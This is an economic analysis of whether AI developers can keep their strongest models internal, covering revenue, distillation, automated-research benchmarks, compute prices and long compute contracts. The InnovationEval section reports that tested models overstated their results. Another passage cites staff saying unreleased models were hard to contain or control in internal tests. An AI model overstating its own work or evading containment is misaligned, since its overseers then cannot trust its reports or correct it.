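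The delay had no visible effect on OpenAI's revenue. Customers could buy Astra for only the last four weeks of the third quarter, yet revenue grew strongly that quarter and then levelled off while Astra was on sale. But a delay of a few weeks is too short to test whether OpenAI could support itself by selling weaker models.

Anthropic's Model 2 is the closest example of a developer keeping a better model than the one it sells. Anthropic's staff used it "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), while customers had Fable 5. But Model 2 was a smaller advance on Mythos 5 than Mythos had been on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. The company has not said how much Model 2 would have earned, and a modest improvement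 might not have justified the cost of preparing it for sale.

### The November debate about internal-only models

The gap between the models developers use and the models they sell seems to have widened since then. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside both companies, who described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. The companies have struggled to contain or control these models in internal tests, they said. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years.

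Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

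Neither company has announced a policy of keeping its best models internal, so there is no effect on revenue to measure yet. A company that did so for safety reasons would have to pay for its chips by selling weaker models, just as it would if it wanted the best ones for research. Some of the people Mills interviewed suggested that it could keep more of the revenue by selling products built on the withheld models.

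Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The employees evidently expect that selling the strongest models will remain profitable, and that the money will give executives a reason to release them.

### Safety, government, distillation and commercial advantage

Developers said they held models back mainly for safety, and their behaviour mostly fits that explanation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google, a competing developer, because Google maintains important software. Anthropic and OpenAI began general sales within about two months, once they judged their safeguards good enough. A developer that mainly wanted to keep its research lead would have had reason to wait longer. Anthropic loosened its safeguards after customers complained about refusals. A September update cut interventions on medical and biology questions by 85%, according to Axios'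 *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Government pressure can keep a model off the market even when its developer wants to sell it. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

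In August, The Information examined whether Anthropic and OpenAI would keep selling their most advanced technology to other companies. *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, 龙's summary of that report for a Chinese financial news site, gives several reasons they might stop, including safety, government pressure, and the companies' worries about distillation. They may also want to keep their best technology for their own applications, according to the summary.

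Distillation gives a developer a reason to hold models back for a fixed time. Suppose competitors can use it to copy a model's abilities within two months of release, and have no other way to keep up. A developer that sells each model immediately will never be more than two months ahead. If it holds each model back for six months, its lead can grow to eight months, and the model on sale will still be two months ahead of the copies. Holding models back would therefore protect its research lead without making its products less competitive. The benefit is smaller if competitors make progress of their own, and larger if copies fall well short of the originals.

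So far, Anthropic has responded to distillation more by blocking it than by withholding models. When its systems flag a request to Fable as part of an attempt to copy the model, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Other customers still get the best model. But a former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation completely was basically impossible. In its August risk report, Anthropic also presented distillation as a safety problem, because a copy could have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Restrictions on copying can therefore serve both safety and commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell from Anthropic's stated reason which mattered more.

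Commercial motives are easier to see when developers restrict particular customers and uses. Anthropic cut OpenAI off from its Claude models in 2025, alleging a breach of contract. After an earlier decision to cut off Windsurf, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan cited scarce compute and also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

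Anthropic placed a similar restriction on one type of work with Fable 5. At launch, it planned to give worse answers, without saying so, to users who seemed to be developing frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that the company was worried about rivals, especially in China, and reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Such requests now go to an Opus model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) justifies the restriction on safety grounds, saying that Fable could speed up other developers who lack adequate safeguards.

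Whatever its motive, a developer that blocks only this kind of work does not need a long lead over competitors, because most customers still get its best model. But the restriction does not free any chips for research.

Restricting access can also reduce a developer's revenue, though the loss may take years to appear. According to The Information, some investors have warned startups that Anthropic may keep its best technology for competing products. The legal AI company Harvey and the coding tool Cursor have begun training their own models to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI. Such customers may leave even if the developer never withholds anything from them. 龙 adds that Anthropic could face a large antitrust investigation if it used its leading position this way.

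### Whether automated research was the reason

In the 2026 cases, no developer chose to give up revenue because AI had automated research. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be "well below the capability level of our human engineers" at AI research and development. In August it said AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, but this was still progress by people and AI working together.

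The cases are therefore better evidence of what a developer loses by withholding a model than of why it would withhold one after automation. They suggest that a developer with strong older models can hold back its best one for a few months and keep growing. A test of the forecast would require a case where a developer kept a model because it was worth more in its own research, even though the developer considered it safe to sell and had the chips to serve it.

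## Whether automated research needs more computing power or less

A developer that keeps a model for its own research gives up revenue in exchange for faster progress. How much money it needs afterwards depends partly on whether automated researchers can keep making progress on the chips it already has. If they can, the developer could stop expanding and fund itself from modest sales or its reserves. If progress still requires large experiments, the automated researchers will have more ideas than its chips can test, and the developer will need money for more chips.

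### Researchers and experiments

Economists use formulas like this one to describe how two inputs combine:

Y = (aL^p + (1 − a)K^p)^(1/p)

Y is research output, L is research labour (by people or AI systems), K is compute for experiments, and a is the weight of labour. The number p measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − p). When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back research.

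Suppose a is 0.5 and L and K both start at 1, so output is also 1. Automation then multiplies labour by a hundred while compute stays the same. With p = −1, output rises to 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1), or about 1.98, and even unlimited labour could not raise it above 2. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the square root of L × K, and the same increase in labour raises output tenfold.

| p | σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour | Further gain from doubling compute |
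|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 98% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 | 63% |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 10 | No limit | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | No limit | 8% |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case p = −0.2, in which labour and compute are complements. Even then, a developer could speed up its research about thirtyfold before a shortage of compute prevented further acceleration.

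The estimate of a hundredfold increase in labour may be too low. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's inference compute could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million AI researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's systems. At the middle estimate of 20 million, 1% of that compute could run the equivalent of 200,000 researchers.

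AI researchers would use some of the chips that could otherwise run experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* therefore argues that a developer should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than those of its best people. That holds only if extra labour adds almost nothing to output. With p = −1, a developer that used a tenth of its chips to multiply its labour by a hundred would raise its output by 78%.

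### What each case means for a developer's finances

The base-case developer pays $60 billion a year for 5 gigawatts of compute. It breaks even by using 1.2 gigawatts for customers, which leaves 3.8 for research. Suppose it wants ten times as much research output. If p is close to 0, a hundredfold increase in labour is enough, and the compute bill stays at $60 billion. If p is −1, it needs both that increase in labour and about five times as much research compute, or 19 gigawatts. With the same split between research and customers, it would need 25 gigawatts in total and $300 billion a year from customers or investors.

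The break-even share is therefore still 24% for a developer that can stay the same size, but it is the 72% calculated earlier for one that has to triple its compute every year.

Developers would still want more chips even if researchers could easily substitute for them. With p = 0.5, doubling compute adds 0.46 units of output before automation and 2.3 units after it, because there are then far more researchers to use each chip. But a developer that couldn't afford the extra chips after automation would miss only an 8% gain in output, compared with a near doubling if p = −1.

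### Why the estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the past behaviour of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They reasoned that when researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will use much more compute per researcher. They had 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024.

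Their first version measured compute in raw calculations and gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output about 35-fold. Their second version measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

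The two versions give different results because, relative to wages, calculations became much cheaper while experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive. Companies bought far more calculations per researcher, as they would if compute could replace labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that experiments near their size became more expensive despite the cheaper calculations. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not replace those experiments with people.

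The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of frontier experiments in their data therefore never changes, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The first estimate is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89 when they calculated chip prices differently, which would make labour and compute weak complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper that both researchers wrote with Cunningham, Althoff and others, calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive".

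Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats whether a method that works on a small model will also work on a large one as a central disagreement. If small experiments are a reliable guide, automated researchers can run huge numbers of them on the chips a developer already has. Otherwise, research becomes more expensive with every increase in model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence for the second possibility. By one estimate, better methods made initial training 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale.

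The results also depend on the weight given to compute. Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". With equal weights and p close to 0, ten times more compute would make it only about three times faster. A fivefold gain requires a weight of about 0.7 on compute. With that weight, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output only fourfold.

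Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute a similar weight, about two thirds. They estimate that doubling all research inputs has produced slightly less than one doubling of efficiency. Automation adds only labour, so its return is about a third of that, which is too small for progress to keep accelerating on fixed compute. They propose that developers give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, which would measure how well labour can replace compute much more directly than old payroll data can.

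In 49% of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), AI progress kept accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. The model's σ of 0.61 describes how well research tasks substitute for one another. The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute their experiments would need, so the 49% is not evidence that a developer could do without more chips for experiments. Tadepalli also warns against reading the figure as a probability.

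### Whether efficiency reduces spending

Automated research could also save money by finding ways to train and run models on fewer chips. In early 2025, after DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable ones, many commentators expected such savings to reduce demand for chips. Epoch AI argued that spending would rise because of a rebound effect, in which something becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that they spend more overall.

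Greater efficiency does not always increase total use of a resource. According to Epoch AI, more efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while more efficient cars have mostly just saved fuel. The history of computing includes both outcomes. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of more than a trillion. As a share of the US economy, spending on computing equipment rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one.

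AI has so far resembled the earlier period. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance in initial training fell about threefold a year, while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. The trend has continued since Epoch AI's essay, according to two articles in *The Epoch Brief*. Stewart (2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Yet the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026).

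These trends show that greater efficiency does not always reduce spending, but they do not show how much it contributed to the increase. Investors might have paid for more chips anyway because they expected AI to become more useful.

Epoch AI gives two reasons for the rebound. Better methods make a large training run more worthwhile, whether or not the developer sells the resulting model. Lower prices also lead customers to buy more AI services and use them in place of other things, including labour. A developer that withholds its best model benefits less from this second effect, so it may want to spend more on compute while having less revenue to pay for it.

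### Tests of AI researchers

Two tests from October 2026 measured different parts of a researcher's job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a training method. The AI agents had to find a method of their own that improved performance as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method that the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

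None of the models came close to matching the human method, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. The comparison covers only one invention, so these percentages are weak evidence of how the models would do on other problems. Still, a developer that relied on these models alone would have missed most of the human method's gain.

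*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models could choose good experiments on problems that someone else had set. Its eight new tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist harmful prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, kept the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each task.

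The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the human experts, though the 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score, the model needed about 17. An average run cost $282, including chips, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

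Choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding compute, so it helps even when labour and compute are complements. In the example with p = −1, a hundredfold increase in labour raised output to about 2. If the AI researchers also got 2.3 times as much out of each experiment, output would be about 4.5. A developer may therefore gain more from a model with better judgement than from millions of extra copies of a mediocre one.

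Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thinking could replace experiments. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. The model was 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but the 95% interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. A run also cost 53% more in total.

TasteVal probably overstates the models' ability, because its tasks give quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, though four tasks were too few to rule out chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments for methods with a component new to the research literature, and found none. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not have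 required invention. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much compute they used, was doubling only every 14.6 months.

Less capable agents may not benefit from better chips. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's Codex agent was moved to faster chips, the average score an automated reviewer gave its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent's weakness was in designing experiments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise identifies creativity and judgement as current limits, and suggests that compute could become a bottleneck once agents overcome them.

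### What developers report

Developers' own reports are closer to real research than these tests, but outsiders cannot easily check them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal measure of capabilities rose at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

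In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models.

The two statements could both be true. AI could be doing a large share of the work that keeps progress steady while further improvements become harder to find. Its contribution may also have grown since the October report. But the report is stronger evidence about speed, because it measured whether progress had sped up and Kavukcuoglu gave no comparable figure. METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled suggests that the effect may differ greatly between developers.

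Automated researchers can increase the demand for chips, as OpenAI's reports show. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company said in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI said this coincided with wider use of Codex and a larger supply of compute, so it is unclear from the increase how much Codex would have achieved on a fixed number of chips.

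### What internal use is worth today

TasteVal can be used to estimate roughly what a model is worth to its developer. If Opus 5.5's advantage applied to the base-case developer's whole research programme, the developer's 3.8 gigawatts of research compute would do the work of 8.7 gigawatts. Renting the extra 4.9 gigawatts would cost about $59 billion a year. If the advantage fell by half, as it roughly did when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the developer would save only about $7 billion a year.

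Even the lower figure would make internal use worthwhile, but the higher one is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's steady progress. Frontier research uses thousands of chips at once, and the teams doing it already know more about their own models than an outside expert does. The developer also gets the saving whether or not it sells the model, so the calculation doesn't give it a reason to withhold the model from sale.

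Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress could accelerate without extra staff or compute only if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. One point is about the difference between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. They estimate that the actual gain since early 2025 has been about 9% per point. That figure is probably too high, because it relies on Anthropic staff's own estimate that AI had made them four times as productive.

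The gain per point seems to be increasing, so AI may yet cross the threshold. Until then, in their model, a developer that stopped adding staff and compute would see its progress slow, however many AI researchers it ran. The model also includes a second loop, in which better AI models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. A developer that withholds its best models weakens that loop while it still needs more compute.

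## Rising compute prices and long contracts

The calculations so far mostly use a price of $12 billion a year for a gigawatt of compute, but that price may rise. If better models let developers earn more from each chip, they will bid more for chips. A developer that withholds its best model may then be unable to match its competitors' bids.

### Why better models can make chips more expensive

When chips are scarce, they go to the highest bidder, and a company can bid up to what it expects to earn from them. Suppose three companies want the same spare gigawatt of computing capacity. One would run an open-weight model on it and earn $20 billion a year, another would earn $30 billion from a fairly good model of its own, and a leading developer would earn $50 billion. The leading developer wins by offering slightly more than $30 billion a year. If a second leading developer joins the bidding,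 the price could approach $50 billion.

Even weak bidders can afford to pay more than the usual rent for compute. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that almost anyone can rent recent Nvidia chips, run the Chinese open-weight model Kimi on them, and earn more than the $10 million to $15 million a year that a megawatt of compute costs. Rents were already starting to rise as a result.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, who is not related to Dylan Patel, argued in a July 2026 blog post that prices could rise much further. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, while a leading developer's compute grew about threefold. If both trends continue, each gigawatt must bring in 3.3 times as much revenue every year. A formula shows where the increase could come from:

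R = C × s × c / (1 − m)

R is revenue, C is compute, s is the share of compute that serves customers and c is the yearly rent for a gigawatt. The margin, m, is the part of revenue left after paying for the compute that served customers. The table starts from a 40% share, an 80% margin and a $12 billion rent, and changes one of them at a time:

| What changes | Now | Needed a year later |
|---|---|---|
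| Share serving customers | 40% | 133%, which is impossible |
| Margin | 80% | 94% |
| Rent per gigawatt | $12bn | $40bn |

Dwarkesh expects developers to resist selling a larger share of their compute, because they want the chips for research, and he finds margins of around 95% implausible. The remaining possibility is higher rents for compute. The spot price, the price of compute without a long contract, had already risen more than 40% since February.

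The argument depends on revenue growing tenfold again, to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which Dwarkesh treats as a hypothetical. Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed. At its third-quarter rate of 47% a quarter, revenue would grow less than fivefold in a year. If rent alone made up the difference, it would rise to about $19 billion per gigawatt, not $40 billion.

Dwarkesh also estimates that if an H100 could run a model as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at engineers' current pay, about 15 times the spot price. Each gigawatt OpenAI had at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 900,000 H100s, so at that rent it would be worth more than $220 billion a year.

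That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because millions of extra software engineers would probably lower what each one earns. Dwarkesh is not sure they would, because economists generally find that skilled immigration does not reduce wages in the long run, but he concedes that AI might add labour too quickly for that to hold. A commenter on the post thought the value could fall to $50,000 once coding agents were common, which is still three times the spot price. But the chip's owner would receive only part of that value, and Dylan Patel thinks customers have so far kept most of the value AI produces.

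### Why supply cannot quickly catch up

Dwarkesh splits the threefold yearly growth in compute into three factors, which multiply to about 3:

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4 | The pace of chip design and manufacturing |
| New chip factories | 1.2 | A shortage of lithography machines until at least 2030 |
| Factories switching from other devices to AI chips | 1.8 | AI already uses most of the advanced production |

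The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. These machines depend on mirrors from Carl Zeiss, which takes years to expand production.

Chipmakers cannot keep switching factories to AI chips for long. Dwarkesh expects AI's share of one of the most advanced manufacturing processes to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Switching the rest would then give AI a one-time increase of only about 16% in capacity on that process. Without further switching, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

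Memory chips are also running short. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Rents for four-year-old H100s had been falling as newer chips arrived, but they have begun to rise sharply.

Demand for AI output seems to be growing faster than the capacity to produce it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that customers want at current prices grows about tenfold. Recent Nvidia chips could still have served all the world's short and medium-length requests in late 2025, but long requests, which AI agents often make, use far more capacity. Epoch AI warns that the demand figures are highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the AI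 companies knows how large their models are.

### A more moderate price forecast

Dylan Patel expects most compute to cost less than $20 billion a gigawatt even at the end of 2027, because most cloud companies need a developer's commitment before they can borrow to build, and so have little bargaining power to demand a high price.

Companies that can build capacity without a customer have more bargaining power. SpaceX and Meta can finance chips themselves, wait until developers are short of compute, and then sell the finished capacity for $25 million to $50 million a megawatt. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips, about twice the spot price by Dwarkesh's estimate.

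The two forecasts are therefore closer than they seem, because Dylan Patel's describes most contracts, while Dwarkesh's describes what a developer pays for additional compute. Patel also expects prices of $25 million to $50 million per megawatt if OpenAI and Anthropic try to reach a combined 100 gigawatts in 2028, which would require them to take 70% to 80% of that year's new compute.

### How withholding weakens a developer's bids

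A developer's break-even share rises with rents. The table shows it for a developer with no outside capital:

| Rent per gigawatt | Revenue of $50bn per gigawatt | Revenue of $25bn per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| $12bn | 24% | 48% |
| $20bn | 40% | 80% |
| $25bn | 50% | 100% |
| $40bn | 80% | 160%, which is impossible |

If compute costs $25 billion a gigawatt, a developer must sell half its compute to cover the cost of all of it, even if it still earns $50 billion from each gigawatt it sells. If withholding its best model halves that revenue, the developer must sell all its compute and has none left for research.

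Rising rents may be less of a problem for a developer that sells its best model, because its revenue could rise too. Dylan Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to earn $70 million to $80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027, if governments let them release their best models. With rent at $20 billion a gigawatt, the break-even share would be 25% to 29%, close to the base case of 24%. The risk is greatest for a developer whose revenue stays flat while competitors' better models push up the price of chips.

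Suppose an additional gigawatt costs $30 billion. A competitor that earns $50 billion from it gains $20 billion, while a developer that earns $25 billion loses $5 billion. The second developer might still buy the gigawatt for research, but it would have to pay with reserves or outside capital. In August 2026, Dylan Patel thought OpenAI and Anthropic were already weakening their position in this way by holding back models for safety. If every leading developer did the same, rents might rise more slowly, because none of them could bid as much.

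Expensive compute also raises what customers will pay for an efficient model. Dwarkesh compares this to the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to two goods makes the better one relatively cheaper. Suppose the best model finishes a job in one chip-hour and a weaker one takes two. Choosing the best model saves the customer $2 of compute if a chip-hour costs $2, and $20 if it costs $20. The developer can therefore charge a much larger premium when compute is expensive, and it gives up that premium if it withholds its best model.

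But higher rents weaken one reason to keep selling. At $25 billion a gigawatt, a year's revenue from one gigawatt pays for only two gigawatts of research the next year, compared with about four in the base case.

### What long contracts protect

A developer that has already contracted for its chips keeps paying the old price for them, but it pays the market price for any compute it adds. Suppose it has 5 gigawatts at $12 billion each when the market price rises to $25 billion. If it adds no compute, its bill stays at $60 billion and its break-even share at 24%. If it triples its compute by renting another 10 gigawatts at the new price, its bill rises to $310 billion and its break-even share to 41%.

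Reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's compute commitments at about $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion, but Parekh explains that these figures measure different things. OpenAI's was a forecast of its spending on compute through 2030, while Anthropic's was a tally by The Information of deals worth up to that amount, covering at least 14.8 gigawatts.

Higher figures soon followed in both cases. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI had raised its own estimate by $256 billion between February and July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that Anthropic's filing of 10 November listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations. The increase came partly from new deals and partly from counting leases.

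Anthropic's largest cloud contracts last well into the 2030s, while its agreements with SpaceX can end much sooner. The cloud figures come from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the SpaceX terms from Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*:

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Must pay any shortfall below the minimum |
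| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Must pay any shortfall, unless Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January or March 2027 |

Estimates of the share of Anthropic's commitments that it must pay regardless of circumstances range from two thirds to four fifths. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's $671.5 billion in signed contracts as non-cancelable. In a September draft of the prospectus, the share was about 80% of $518 billion, including most of $161.2 billion in equipment leases related to Broadcom, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. By November, about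 $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments could be terminated or depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). The remaining commitments, roughly three quarters of the total, were firm.

Much less is public about OpenAI's contracts. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Most have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI would owe if it stopped selling.

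Anthropic warns investors that suppliers who cannot get financing may deliver capacity late, at a different price or not at all, so a minimum payment does not guarantee a low price. OpenAI faces the same risk, although Oracle said in November that it had fully funded its OpenAI contract after raising $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

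Anthropic is trying to gain more control through Anthropic Direct, a programme in which it leases chips and partners run dedicated data centres for it. Forlini reports that the rent totals $125.2 billion over five-year leases. A company that owns its chips and data centres is even better protected from rising rents. If its costs are near Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year for a typical one-gigawatt site, it can break even by selling 17% of its compute, no matter how much market rents rise.

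Developers with cheap compute could also rent some of it out. A developer that pays $12 billion a gigawatt and can charge others $40 billion would cover its whole compute bill by renting out 30% of its compute, even with no customers for its models. If it could charge only $25 billion, it would have to rent out 48%. But its contracts would have to allow this, and the buyers able to pay such prices would probably be competing developers.

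### The SpaceX leases

SpaceX has shown that a company can earn a lot by renting compute to a competitor. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). In a filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX described training its own model, Grok 5, at one of its Colossus data centres while giving other companies access to some of its capacity.

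By October the companies had expanded the deal. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year combined.

Unlike a fixed ten-year contract, these agreements let either Anthropic or SpaceX leave early. Under the October terms, either company could leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity. The leases therefore let Anthropic cut its bill if demand falls, but they give it little protection if market prices rise.

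Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX's compute first, because Anthropic plans to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. But if SpaceX withdrew in the spring, the replacement might not be ready, and Anthropic might have to bid for new compute at short notice. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments by the end of September 2027.

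### Why the commitments force developers to keep earning

Long contracts protect a developer from rising prices, but they also leave it with a bill it cannot reduce. Anthropic describes the consequence in its prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Its customers have committed to much less. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. By June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, only 15% of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes for the year from October.

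Anthropic could still survive for a while without sales on its September reserves and the money from its listing, which total about $213 billion. Its commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If its other costs stayed near $20 billion a year, the money would last just under two years, but the contracts continue for years after that.

OpenAI's plans also assume large sales. Stan reports that the presentation with the $856 billion compute bill also projected that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in. If both figures cover the same years, customers would have to pay at least $578 billion of the compute bill.

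Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic tries to limit this risk by planning its compute purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. According to EconoTimes, the company should still be able to meet its obligations in that scenario. The plan would not protect Anthropic if it chose to give up most of its sales.

### What could lower prices

New factories would eventually end the shortage, and building them could be hugely profitable. Dwarkesh estimated on the podcast that $6 billion of factory investment would add a gigawatt of chips every year. Over five years, AI companies could earn more than $1 trillion from those chips. But suppliers further up the supply chain react slowly. Dylan Patel expects ASML to make about 100 of its most advanced machines in 2030, and does not expect developers' money to speed up the supply chain much before 2029. In the meantime,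 restrictions on data centres could reduce supply further.

Past shortages are a reason for caution about these forecasts. Dwarkesh recalls that Paul Ehrlich bet that a basket of commodities would rise in price between 1980 and 1990, and lost as people found new supplies and substitutes. Dwarkesh thinks compute is different because its supply responds much more slowly, but he expects it to become cheap again once robots can build chips from raw materials.

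More efficient models could lower prices sooner, unless the extra use they encourage takes more chips than they save. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models that quickly match today's best, while access to the newest abilities becomes more expensive. Second Thoughts predicts that the equivalent of a $200 monthly subscription will be available for $20 within a year. Such rapid price drops would hurt a developer that sells only older models, because the rent on its chips might not fall as quickly.

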